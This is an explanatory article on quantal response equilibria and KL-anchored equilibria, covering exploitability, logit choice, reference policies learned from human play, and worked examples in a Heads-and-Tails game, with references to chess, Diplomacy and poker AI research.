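# Quantal response equilibria and KL-anchored equilibria: exploitability and human-likeness in game play

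## What are Nash equilibrium, exploitability and a reference policy?

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Its standard prediction, the Nash equilibrium, assumes that every player makes the best possible reply to everyone else, but real players often don't. In a quantal response equilibrium, players still reply to each other, but their replies are noisy, so they are more likely to choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones. A KL-anchored equilibrium adds a penalty for each player who departs from a reference policy, which is often learned from records of human games. Quantal response equilibrium comes from the study of choices in laboratory games. AI researchers have used KL-anchored equilibria to build programs that play chess, Go, Diplomacy and Hanabi well while playing roughly as people do.

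Both ideas modify the Nash equilibrium, so the Nash equilibrium has to come first.

### Payoffs, policies and best replies

A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function that gives each player a number for every combination of actions. Each player wants to maximize their average payoff. A policy (economists usually say "mixed strategy") gives the probability of each action in each situation a player can face. It is a single list of probabilities when everyone moves once and simultaneously, but a long table in poker, where players can face many situations. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) solved a simplified three-player poker game by hand. In the solution, for example, the first player opens on a high card with probability 0.308.

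A best reply is a policy that earns the most against the other players' fixed policies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one, provided players may randomise. He also gave a practical test. Policies form an equilibrium exactly when every action a player uses with positive probability earns that player at least as much as any other action would, given the others' policies. A player who mixes two actions in equilibrium must therefore earn the same from both.

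In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to zero at every outcome, so in a two-player game such as chess or Go, one player's gain is the other's loss. In general-sum games, payoffs don't have to add up to zero. In the card game Hanabi, for example, all players share one score, so their interests don't conflict.

### A game of Heads and Tails

Two players, Row and Column, each choose Heads or Tails without seeing the other's choice. Column then pays Row the amount in the table.

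| | Column plays Heads | Column plays Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Heads** | 2 | 0 |
| **Row plays Tails** | 0 | 1 |

In any equilibrium, both players must randomise. If Row always played Heads, Column would play Tails and pay nothing. Row would then switch to Tails, Column to Heads, and Row back to Heads.

Let p be the probability that Row plays Heads and q the probability that Column does. Row's average payoff is

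u(p, q) = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Heads earns Row 2q on average and Tails earns 1 − q. By Nash's test, Row mixes only if these are equal, which gives q = 1/3. Column pays 2p on average when playing Heads and 1 − p when playing Tails, and setting these equal gives p = 1/3. Each player therefore plays Heads with probability 1/3, and Row receives 2/9 + 4/9 = 2/3 on average. This is the value of the game, the highest average payoff that Row can guarantee and the lowest to which Column can limit Row.

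Row mostly avoids Heads in equilibrium, even though Heads carries Row's bigger prize. Row's equilibrium probabilities are the ones at which Column can't gain by changing its strategy, and they don't depend on how attractive Row finds each option. If Row leaned toward Heads, Column would always play Tails.

### How exploitability measures distance from equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of a pair of policies is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best reply. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, a 2022 paper on learning algorithms, uses this definition and notes that the sum is zero if and only if the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

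Suppose Row and Column each toss a fair coin to choose between Heads and Tails. Row receives 3/4 on average. Row's best reply to Column's coin toss is always to play Heads, which earns Row 1 on average, a gain of 1/4. Column's best reply to Row's coin toss is always to play Tails, which lowers Row's average to 1/2, a gain of 1/4 for Column. The exploitability of uniform play is the sum of these gains, 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

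Published exploitability figures follow different conventions. In the software library described in *OpenSpiel* (2019), "NashConv" is the sum and "exploitability" is the sum divided by the number of players. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) also uses the average. By that convention, the two coin-tossers have an exploitability of 1/4, which a reader must double before comparing it with a sum.

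The sum has a useful property, which *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) states for games with many stages. Write v for the value of the game. Row's gain subtracts the current payoff u(p, q) and Column's gain adds it, so it cancels:

exploitability = max over p′ of u(p′, q) − min over q′ of u(p, q′)
= [v − min over q′ of u(p, q′)] + [max over p′ of u(p′, q) − v].

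The first bracket depends only on Row's policy and the second only on Column's. Each measures how far that player falls short of the value of the game in the worst case. If Row tosses a coin, Row can end up with as little as 1/2, a shortfall of 1/6. If Column tosses a coin, Column can lose as much as 1, a shortfall of 1/3. The total is again 1/2, but Column's shortfall is twice Row's, a difference that doesn't appear in the two equal deviation gains. Because each bracket depends on only one policy, we can also score a single policy without specifying an opponent.

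### Why the measure is clean only for two players with opposed interests

Nash (1950) observed in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the players the same average payoffs. Equilibrium policies in these games are also interchangeable: if Row takes a policy from one equilibrium and Column takes one from another, the pair is still an equilibrium. An equilibrium policy is good in such a game because it guarantees a player at least the equilibrium payoff, on average, against any opponent.

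Neither fact holds in general. In one of Nash's examples from 1951, two players each choose between two actions, and each earns 1 if they choose the same action and loses 10 if they don't. Both ways of matching are equilibria. So is the pair of policies in which each player tosses a coin, where each loses 4.5 on average. No player can gain by changing only their own policy at any of these equilibria, so a measure based on deviation gains is zero at all three. Playing an equilibrium policy also doesn't protect a player from losses. When both players choose the first action, neither can gain by switching, but if one does switch, the other's payoff drops from 1 to −10.

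Games with more than two players can have the same problem even when payoffs sum to zero. If we add a bystander to Nash's matching game who makes no choices and whose payoff brings the total to zero, we get a three-player zero-sum game with all the problems of the original. Brown and Sandholm (2019), whose program Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player poker, give a less artificial example, the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be far from the others. Every evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, and players who each compute one separately will almost certainly not end up evenly spaced.

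Researchers then have two substitutes. One is to keep reporting gains from unilateral deviation. A small gain means the set of policies is stable, but it does not guarantee any particular payoff. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, report the largest gain any single player could make rather than the sum of all players' gains, because the sum can hide changes. In one of their examples, a revised policy lowers one player's possible gain from 1 to 0 and raises the other's from 1 to 2, so the largest gain doubles while the sum stays at 2.

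The other substitute is to play the policy against a population and record its score. Brown and Sandholm judged Pluribus by its results against people because they doubted that any equilibrium concept was the right target for six players. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) did something similar for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances and betrayals. It filled each game's seven seats at random from a pool of eight programs, so an average program scores one seventh, about 14.3%. Such scores are easy to understand, but they depend on the pool as much as on the policy, and a different pool could change how the programs rank.

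Even in two-player zero-sum games, exploitability only measures how a policy does against its worst-case opponent, which it may never face. In Heads and Tails, Row's equilibrium policy earns exactly 2/3 against every Column. If Column tosses a coin, Row could earn 1 by always playing Heads, but to do better than 2/3, Row needs to know how Column plays. Exploitability is also hard to compute in large games, because finding an exact best reply requires working through the whole game. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, could only approximate it for games as small as a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves.

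### Entropy, KL divergence and reference policies

Entropy measures how random a policy is. For a policy π, it equals −Σ π(a) log π(a), summed over actions. With natural logarithms, entropy is log 2 ≈ 0.69 for a fair coin, about 0.64 for the equilibrium policy of Heads and Tails, and 0 for a policy that always plays Heads. If a player values entropy as well as payoff, their best reply spreads probability over several actions, which is one way to derive the noisy replies of quantal response equilibrium.

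KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one policy lies from another:

KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)).

The KL divergence KL(π‖τ) is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The divergence from the fair coin is about 0.06 for the equilibrium policy of Heads and Tails and 0.69 for "always Heads". The order of the two policies matters. KL(π‖τ) is infinite if π uses an action to which τ gives no probability, but not merely because τ uses actions that π never does. When τ is uniform over n actions, the divergence equals log n minus the entropy of π, so penalizing divergence from the uniform policy is the same as rewarding entropy, up to a constant.

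A reference policy, or anchor, is a fixed policy τ that a player is penalized for deviating from. The penalty is subtracted from the player's payoff and is proportional to KL(π‖τ), where π is the player's own policy. Sokota and colleagues call τ a magnet, and researchers working on search algorithms often call it a prior. The reference policy does not have to play the game well or come from people, and it can be uniform.

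The anchors of most interest here are imitation policies, which are models trained on recorded games to predict the human's next move. This method is also called behavioural cloning. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) describes its target as the distribution of moves that a player of a given strength would choose, including mistakes. Maia-3, a chess model from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), was trained on online games. It takes the recent positions and both players' ratings as input and assigns a probability to every legal move. Its training objective for moves does not include winning.

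### How to measure likeness to human play

Most of the evidence uses "human-likeness" in a narrow sense, to mean predicting recorded human choices. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) reports the two usual measures. The first, top-choice accuracy, is the share of positions in which the human played the policy's most probable move. The second is the average probability that the policy gave to the human's move.

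A model can match human moves more often than another model does, yet give those moves less probability on average. On 127,852 chess positions from rapid games, Siu and Istead found that an earlier imitation model called Allie matched 56.0% of human moves and one of their own models matched 54.9%, but their model gave the human's move a higher average probability (44.3% against 43.5%).

Heads and Tails shows how this happens. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people in Row's seat play Heads 60% of the time.

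| Row's policy | Top-choice accuracy | Average probability of the choice made | Average negative log probability | Worst-case shortfall from the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Heads | 60% | 0.60 | infinite | 0.67 |
| Heads 60% (exact copy of people) | 60% | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Heads 33% (Nash equilibrium) | 40% | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0 |

Top-choice accuracy cannot separate the exact copy from a policy that never varies, and average probability favours the policy that never varies. The fourth column fixes this by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability, which heavily penalises a policy for ruling out something people do. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) uses this measure for chess. The exact copy gets the lowest possible score. Any other policy scores higher by the KL divergence of human play from that policy, which is about 0.15 for the equilibrium policy.

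A policy can also predict human moves fairly well and still not make mistakes the way people do. Dziwniel and Lu compared two chess models on positions where the human was nearly out of time. People blundered in 11.6% of these positions, the model without access to the clock in 9.5%, and the model with access to it in 11.4%. In severe time trouble, the two models' top-choice accuracy differed by only about 2.5 percentage points.

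### The problem that anchored equilibria address

The last column of that table conflicts with the others, and the same conflict appears in real games. On 11.3 million chess positions, Siu and Istead found that the move-choosing network of Leela Chess Zero, a very strong engine trained by self-play, matched 43% of human moves, while Allie matched 57%. Jacob and colleagues tested two Diplomacy programs also trained by self-play, which matched 29.1% and 37.8% of the orders people gave. Models trained to imitate people, by contrast, can play worse than the people they copy. Jacob and colleagues judged that a chess model trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 played clearly below that level except in the fastest games, and that Go programs trained on master games had not got past the middle expert ranks. In their Diplomacy pool, the imitation policy scored 7.9%, a little over half an equal share.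 They suspect that strong players calculate ahead, and that a model which only predicts the next move captures too little of that calculation.

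## What is a quantal response equilibrium?

A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) predicts players' mistakes from payoffs. The more a mistake would lower a player's payoff, the less often the player makes it. An imitation policy, by contrast, learns people's mistakes from records of their play, without taking payoffs into account. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, based the equilibrium on statistical models of individual choice, which came from psychology (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005, *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*). For example, people asked which of two lights is brighter seldom get it wrong when the difference is large, but their answers approach 50/50 as the difference shrinks. In a QRE, players compare the average payoffs of their actions in the same imperfect way.

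### From disturbed payoffs to an equilibrium

Let u(a) be the average payoff of action a, given how the other players behave. McKelvey and Palfrey add a random disturbance ε(a) to the payoff of each action, so that the player compares

û(a) = u(a) + λ ε(a)

across actions and picks the highest. The number λ > 0 sets the size of the noise. The disturbances average zero, have a probability density, and are independent from one player to the next. Only the player concerned observes them.

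A player's quantal response function turns the average payoffs of the actions into choice probabilities. The disturbances determine these probabilities by determining how often each action has the highest disturbed payoff. With two actions, the player prefers a to b when ε(b) − ε(a) is less than (u(a) − u(b))/λ, so only the payoff gap relative to λ matters. If the disturbances are independent and identically distributed across actions, each action has probability one half when the gap is zero, and the probability of a rises smoothly as u(a) − u(b) increases. A best reply instead jumps from never choosing a to always choosing it when the gap changes from negative to positive.

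In a game, the average payoff of each action depends on how the other players act, and they are noisy too. McKelvey and Palfrey assume that every player has correct beliefs about the others' probabilities. Row knows how often Column slips, but not whether Column will slip this time. Given any set of policies, we can compute the average payoff of every action and apply the quantal response functions to get a new set of policies. A QRE is a fixed point of this procedure, meaning a set of policies that it returns unchanged.

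Every finite game has at least one quantal response equilibrium. Because the disturbances have a density, a small change in policies produces a small change in average payoffs and then a small change in choice probabilities. The map from policies to choice probabilities is therefore continuous, and it takes the set of all policies into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that such a map has a fixed point, which here is an equilibrium, when the set is convex, bounded and includes its edges. The policies of a finite game form such a set. In Heads and Tails it is the unit square of pairs (p, q).

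Because players in a QRE have correct beliefs, they respond to one another's mistakes, and the effects can add up. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a claim, both receive the lower of the two, and the lower claimant also takes a bonus from the other. Each player wants to undercut the other, so in the Nash equilibrium both make the lowest permitted claim. But when the bonus is small, claiming slightly too much loses a player little, so noisy players make high claims, which makes high claims more profitable for everyone else. Goeree and colleagues note that for some payoffs, the usual form of QRE puts almost all the probability at the top of the range.

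A QRE's predictions also depend on how the disturbances are distributed. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that a QRE can reproduce any pattern of play in a single game if the researcher may let the disturbances depend on one another or have different distributions for different actions. Applications nearly always assume independent, identically distributed disturbances, and most also assume one particular distribution.

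### The logit formula

That distribution is the extreme-value distribution, under which a disturbance falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). (Its mean is about 0.58 and not zero, but subtracting the same constant from every disturbance changes no comparison.) Action a wins if ε(b) is below ε(a) + (u(a) − u(b))/λ for every other action b. Suppose ε(a) equals x. The disturbances are independent, so the probability that a wins is the product of the separate probabilities for each b. Averaging that product over all values of x gives

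P(a) = ∫ e^(−x) exp(−S e^(−x)) dx = 1/S, where S = Σ exp((u(b) − u(a))/λ).

The sum runs over all actions, including a itself. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/S by exp(u(a)/λ) gives the logit formula:

P(a) = exp(u(a)/λ) / Σ exp(u(b)/λ).

A logit QRE is a QRE in which every player responds by this formula. An action that earns λ more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be played, and one that earns 5λ more is about 150 times as likely. Every action has a positive probability.

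The size of λ can only be interpreted relative to the units of payoff. *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* (Bland and Turocy, 2024) notes that, in the logit form, multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten. Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs has no effect. At λ = 1, the noise added to each action's payoff has a standard deviation of about 1.28, which is large in a game like Heads and Tails, where payoffs run from 0 to 2.

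Some papers use λ for the weight on noise, and others use it for precision, which is the reciprocal. Much of the economics literature, including Bland and Turocy, uses exp(λu(a)), so a high λ means precise choices and a low λ means noisy ones. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey wrote μ for the amount of noise in 2005, but λ for precision in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (2018). One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting always yields at least 4 more than cooperating. With a precision of 0.4, players still cooperate roughly 15% of the time. Written as a weight on noise, that precision is λ = 2.5. Someone who mistook 0.4 for the weight on noise would predict cooperation about once in 22,000 choices.

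### The same formula from entropy

The logit formula also follows from a problem with no disturbances in it. Suppose a player chooses a policy π to maximise average payoff plus λ times entropy,

Σ π(a) u(a) + λ H(π),

where H(π) is the entropy of π. Write σ for the logit policy and Z for the sum in its denominator, so that log σ(a) = u(a)/λ − log Z. Putting this into the definition of KL(π‖σ) and rearranging gives

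Σ π(a) u(a) + λ H(π) = λ log Z − λ KL(π‖σ).

The term λ log Z doesn't depend on π. KL divergence is zero when π equals σ and positive otherwise, so the logit policy is the only maximiser.

A logit QRE is therefore an exact Nash equilibrium of a modified game in which each player's payoff includes λ times the entropy of their own policy. Rewarding entropy is equivalent to penalising KL divergence from uniform play, so logit QRE is the KL-anchored equilibrium with a uniform reference policy.

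In this version, λ is the amount of payoff that a player will give up for one more unit of entropy. Bland and Turocy describe the same trade-off in the other direction, with logit replies as the most random policies that earn at least a given total payoff when the other players' behaviour is held fixed.

### What the noise might be

The formula doesn't explain why people fail to choose the best action. Haile and colleagues, following McKelvey and Palfrey, describe two economic explanations. The first is that players want the best action but misjudge what the actions earn, perhaps because working it out takes effort. If so, one person facing the same choice twice may choose differently, and practice should help. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, first posted in 2023, describes this idea as one of the original motivations for QRE, since learning to play a best reply may be hard or may take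 a lot of experience. On this account, λ should fall as players see more of the payoffs their actions bring. This explanation fits a little awkwardly with the assumption of correct beliefs, because it describes players who misjudge their own payoffs yet know exactly how often everyone else errs.

The other explanation is that players make no mistakes. A model's payoffs leave out things that people care about, such as risk, envy or the welfare of the other player, and a disturbance may stand for one of these hidden tastes. Each player knows their own tastes but only the distribution of other people's, and plays a best reply given what they really want. Haile and colleagues note that under these conditions a QRE is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the standard equilibrium concept for games with private information. Exploitability is then a poor guide to what players lose, because it counts only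 the payoffs in the model. There is also no reason for λ to fall with practice, and if tastes are stable, play should vary mostly between people rather than within one person's choices.

The entropy derivation suggests another interpretation, in which the player knows the payoffs and has no hidden tastes, but acting precisely takes effort. The penalty for this effort is zero for uniform play and λ log n for always choosing the same one of n actions. The player decides how precisely to act and accepts the errors that remain. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, credit this derivation to earlier economists and call the choice of an entropic penalty somewhat arbitrary. A different penalty function would give a different formula.

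All of these accounts lead to the same probabilities, so a researcher can't distinguish them from choice frequencies in a single game. That would take other evidence, such as whether individuals repeat their choices or whether noise falls with experience. Many users of QRE don't take the disturbances literally. Haile and colleagues find a natural appeal in the idea that people choose strategies that are usually close to the best.

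### Heads and Tails with noisy players

In the Heads and Tails game, Heads earns Row 3q − 1 more than Tails on average. For Column the gap is 1 − 3p. The logit QRE therefore solves two equations at once:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(3q − 1)/λ))
q = 1 / (1 + exp((3p − 1)/λ)).

They have no tidy general solution, but a few rounds of trial and error on a calculator are enough.

| λ | Row plays Heads (p) | Column plays Heads (q) | Exploitability |
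|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (uniform play) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.534 | 0.425 | 0.385 |
| 1 | 0.522 | 0.362 | 0.246 |
| 0.72 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 0.1 | 0.359 | 0.314 | 0.045 |
| approaching 0 (Nash) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |

Row plays Heads more often than the Nash probability of 1/3 at every positive λ. Suppose instead that Row played Heads at most a third of the time. Column's expected payoff from Heads would then be at least as high as from Tails, so Column would play Heads at least half the time. Heads would then give Row a higher expected payoff than Tails, so Row would play Heads more than half the time, which contradicts the assumption.

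The size of the prize causes this. Row's own preference for the bigger prize doesn't affect how often Row plays Heads in the Nash equilibrium, but a noisy Row responds to it directly. Noise pulls both players' probability of Heads from 1/3 toward 1/2. When Column plays Heads more than 1/3 of the time, Row earns more from Heads than from Tails, so noise and payoffs both push Row toward Heads. When Row plays Heads more than 1/3 of the time, Column does better with Tails, so payoffs push Column away from Heads while noise pushes Column toward it. At λ = 1, Heads earns Row about 0.72 and Tails about 0.64, so Row plays Heads 52% of the time. At λ = 0.1, Column's incentive to avoid Heads outweighs the noise, and Column plays Heads slightly less often than in the Nash equilibrium.

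Most of the exploitability at λ = 1 comes from Row's policy. Column could hold Row to about 0.48 by knowing that policy, which is 0.19 below the value of the game, while Row could get only 0.06 above the value by knowing Column's.

In the last rows of the table, hardly any noise remains, but the players still mix instead of always taking the better action because the payoff gaps shrink along with the noise. At λ = 0.1, Tails earns Row only about 0.06 more than Heads. That gap is roughly half of λ, which is small enough that Row still mixes. As λ goes to zero, the gap goes to zero at the same rate, and in the limit the players are exactly indifferent.

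### From pure noise to a Nash equilibrium

When λ is very large, payoff differences hardly matter and every action gets nearly the same probability. If the policies converge as λ falls toward zero, their limit is always a Nash equilibrium. To see why, suppose action b earns d less than action a in the limit. When λ is near zero, the logit formula makes b's probability roughly exp(−d/λ) times a's, and this factor goes to zero as λ does. In the limit, players therefore use only best replies, which is the condition for a Nash equilibrium.

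Some Nash equilibria are not limits of this kind. In a game where two players each earn 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise, both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching alone. But a noisy opponent sometimes chooses A, so A earns more than B on average. Each player therefore chooses A more than half the time at every λ, so both choosing B can't be the limit.

A two-player zero-sum game has exactly one logit QRE for each λ. If we subtract the other player's entropy bonus from each player's payoff, best replies don't change and the modified game becomes zero-sum. As in an ordinary zero-sum game, any equilibrium policy for Row then forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy for Column. So if a player had two different equilibrium policies, both would be best replies to the same opposing policy. This is impossible because the entropy term makes every best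 reply unique.

Other games can have several logit QREs at the same λ. One example uses the payoff table of Heads and Tails but gives both players the amount in it, so that they want to match. In its three Nash equilibria, both players play Heads, both play Tails, or each plays Heads with probability 1/3. In any logit QRE, the players play Heads with the same probability p, which solves p = 1/(1 + exp(−(3p − 1)/λ)). The only solution at λ = 1 is about 0.80, but there are three solutions when λ is below about 0.32. At λ = 0.3, for example, both players may play Heads 99.9%, 19% or 6% of the time.

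As λ changes, these solutions trace out curves. One starts from the coin toss at infinite λ, passes through a 0.80 probability of Heads at λ = 1 and ends with both players always choosing Heads. McKelvey and Palfrey call the curve that starts at uniform play the principal branch. They showed that in almost all games it leads to a single Nash equilibrium, so it can be used to choose among equilibria. The remaining solutions in the matching game form a separate curve, which runs from both playing Tails to the mixed equilibrium and turns back at λ ≈ 0.32. Bland and Turocy explain that in almost all games the number of logit QREs at a given λ is odd, and every curve except the principal branch connects two Nash equilibria and turns back somewhere between them. The principal branch can also turn back in some games, so following it sometimes requires raising λ before lowering it again.

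Turocy showed in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* that in games with two players and two actions each, the principal branch leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium, provided the responses satisfy a monotonicity condition. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose action earns more against an opponent who chooses each action with equal probability. In the matching game, both playing Heads is risk-dominant and also pays best, but the risk-dominant equilibrium doesn't always pay best. If one action is safe and the other pays well only when both players choose it, the branch may lead to the safe one. Friedman and Mauersberger reach essentially the same result, under conditions on the payoffs, and show that it holds for a wider family of noisy responses than logit.

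### Agent QRE, for games with several moves

In Heads and Tails, each player moves once. When players move several times, it matters whether noise affects a whole plan or each separate move.

One approach lists every complete plan a player could make for the game and treats the choice among plans as a single decision. This list, with its payoffs, is the game's normal form. *Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Hou, 2026) starts from the logit QRE of the normal form. The number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the game, so Hou rewrites the problem using sequences of actions, whose number grows only linearly with the number of decision points.

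McKelvey and Palfrey took another approach in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998). In their agent QRE, a separate agent with the player's payoffs makes the choice at each decision point. Fresh noise affects each choice, and agents who move early account for the noise in later choices, including those made by the same player's other agents.

The agent QRE and the QRE over whole plans can differ even in a game with one player. Suppose the player can stop and receive 1, or continue and then choose between 2 and 0, with λ = 1. In the agent QRE, a player who continues takes the 2 with probability 0.88, so continuing has an average payoff of 1.76, and the logit formula makes the player continue 68% of the time. If we instead apply the formula once to three plans (stop, continue and take 2, or continue and take 0), the player continues 76% of the time. The probability is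 higher because choosing among whole plans in effect adds the entropy of the later choice to its average payoff, which raises the value of continuing from 1.76 to 2.13. In the agent QRE, the agent who makes the first move counts only the average payoff of what follows.

The chance of continuing also depends on how the plans are listed. A complete plan specifies what the player would do after continuing, even if the plan is to stop, so a full list contains two versions of stopping. The logit formula counts both as separate options, which lowers the chance of continuing to 61%.

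The example also shows that agent QRE violates the invariance principle, which says that play shouldn't change when a game is redrawn without really changing the options. Offering Stop, 2 and 0 as a single three-way choice gives different odds from offering them in two steps. McKelvey and Palfrey treat this as a prediction about people, and report that it agrees with some experiments on games that differ only in this way.

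The two concepts can make different predictions even when there is almost no noise. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a market. If it stays out, it earns 1.5 and the incumbent earns 3. If it enters, the incumbent can share the market, which gives the entrant 2 and the incumbent 1, or start a price war, which gives both 0. Let λ = 0.05. In the agent QRE, the incumbent chooses only after the entrant has come in, so it almost always shares, and the entrant comes in more than 99.99% of the time.

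The normal form of the same game has a logit QRE with nearly the opposite outcome. The entrant comes in less than 0.01% of the time, and the incumbent plans a price war about half the time. Because entry is so rare, planning a war barely lowers the incumbent's expected payoff, so the incumbent chooses between the plans almost at random. A 50% risk of war is enough to keep the entrant out. This remains true as λ goes to zero. According to Turocy (2010), *Computing sequential equilibria using agent quantal response equilibria*, the limits of agent QRE are always sequential equilibria, in which every planned move must be a best reply at the point where the player would make it, even if play never gets there, so agent QRE rules out such threats in the limit.

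## What changes when players are pulled toward a chosen reference policy?

In a logit QRE, only payoffs distinguish one action from another, so players would choose uniformly at random if payoffs stopped mattering. People rarely start from a uniform distribution. A chess position may have thirty legal moves, and an experienced player never seriously considers most of them. A KL-anchored equilibrium keeps the noisy replies of QRE but replaces the uniform distribution with a reference policy, which can put most of its weight on the few moves that people do consider.

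### The anchored payoff and the best reply

Give each player i a reference policy τ_i and a regularisation strength λ_i > 0. Jacob and colleagues define the player's anchored payoff as

U_i(π) = u_i(π) − λ_i KL(π_i‖τ_i),

where π lists everyone's policies, π_i is the player's own, and u_i(π) is the player's average payoff in the original game. A KL-anchored equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game with these payoffs, so no player can raise their own anchored payoff by changing only their own policy. Players may have different anchors and different strengths.

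The best reply comes from the same rearrangement that produced the logit formula. Hold the other players fixed, drop the index i, and let u(a) be the average payoff of action a. Define

σ(a) = τ(a) exp(u(a)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ τ(b) exp(u(b)/λ).

Putting log σ(a) = log τ(a) + u(a)/λ − log Z into the definition of KL(π‖σ) gives

Σ π(a) u(a) − λ KL(π‖τ) = λ log Z − λ KL(π‖σ).

As before, the last term makes σ the only best reply. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) uses this identity to prove uniqueness in the same way. In short,

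π_i(a) ∝ τ_i(a) exp(u_i(a)/λ_i),

where ∝ means that we divide by the sum over actions to make the probabilities add up to one. A uniform τ cancels in that division and leaves the logit formula.

The anchor sets the initial odds between two actions, and the difference in their payoffs multiplies those odds by some factor. If the anchor makes a ten times as likely as b, b must earn about 2.3λ more than a for the player to choose them equally often. The player follows the anchor when λ is very large and plays a best response among the actions the anchor allows when λ is close to zero.

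A player can always choose τ and incur no penalty, so the best reply π must earn at least λ KL(π‖τ) more than τ would against the same opponents. If payoffs span a range D, the divergence of π from τ is therefore at most D/λ. Jacob and colleagues also prove this bound for the policies their algorithm produces in the long run.

### Heads and Tails when Row leans toward Heads

Suppose Row's anchor plays Heads 80% of the time, perhaps because people in Row's seat like the bigger prize, while Column's anchor is uniform. Row's anchor makes Heads four times as likely as Tails, so log 4 ≈ 1.39 enters Row's equation:

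p = 1 / (1 + exp(−log 4 − (3q − 1)/λ))
q = 1 / (1 + exp((3p − 1)/λ)).

The table compares the solutions with the logit QRE, in which both anchors are uniform.

| λ | Row plays Heads (uniform anchor) | Column plays Heads (uniform anchor) | Row plays Heads (80% anchor) | Column plays Heads (Row has 80% anchor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 50% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 53% | 43% | 80% | 33% |
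| 1 | 52% | 36% | 74% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 31% | 60% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 31% | 37% | 27% |
| approaching 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Column's anchor stays the same, but at λ = 1 Column plays Heads 23% of the time instead of 36%, because Row's habit of playing Heads lowers Column's payoff from Heads. Heads then earns Row only 0.45 on average, while Tails earns 0.77. This difference moves Row only from 80% Heads to 74%, because always playing Tails would carry a penalty of 1.61, far more than the extra payoff.

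The habit lowers Row's average payoff at λ = 1 to about 0.53, compared with 0.68 when both anchors are uniform. Row would earn 0.90 if both players simply followed their anchors, but Column adjusts to Row's habit and removes that advantage. Against Column's adjusted strategy, Row still earns slightly more than the anchor would (0.53 against 0.52), as the argument above guarantees, but that guarantee doesn't protect Row from the adjustment itself.

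### The anchor as a bonus for each action

Since τ(a) equals exp(log τ(a)), we can move the anchor inside the exponential:

π(a) ∝ exp((u(a) + λ log τ(a))/λ).

This is the logit formula with λ log τ(a) added to the payoff of action a. If all players share the same λ, a KL-anchored equilibrium is therefore the logit QRE of a game with these adjusted payoffs. In the example at λ = 1, we add log 0.8 ≈ −0.22 to Row's payoffs from Heads and log 0.2 ≈ −1.61 to those from Tails. Only the difference matters, so giving Row an extra 1.39 for playing Heads has the same effect.

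The equivalence is useful because theorems and software for logit QRE also apply to anchored equilibria. It doesn't show that Row enjoys playing Heads, since a habit, a convention or a teacher's advice could produce the same probabilities. The bonus also grows and shrinks with λ, and there is no reason to expect a real taste for Heads to do that. Suppose practice lowers λ from 1 to 0.1. If Row has a fixed taste for Heads worth 1.39, Heads is the better action whatever Column does, and Row plays it 98% of the time. If Row has a fixed anchor instead, Row plays Heads 37% of the time. Comparing choices before and after practice could therefore separate these explanations, which choices at a single λ can't do.

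Economists have derived nearly the same formula from the cost of information. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, study a person who is unsure of each action's payoff and can learn more at a cost of λ per unit of uncertainty removed. The best strategy chooses each action with probability proportional to a weight times exp(payoff/λ), where the weight is how often the person chooses that action overall. An action that looked attractive beforehand keeps a fairly high probability even when its true payoff is low. These weights depend on the person's beliefs and on λ, whereas an anchor stays fixed. *Inattention to States and Characteristics* (2025) adds a KL penalty for departing from a fixed distribution. One parameter shifts the weights from those the person chooses to that fixed distribution.

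Mattsson and Weibull's *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes* develops the effort interpretation of logit. In this interpretation, the anchor describes what the player does when making no effort.

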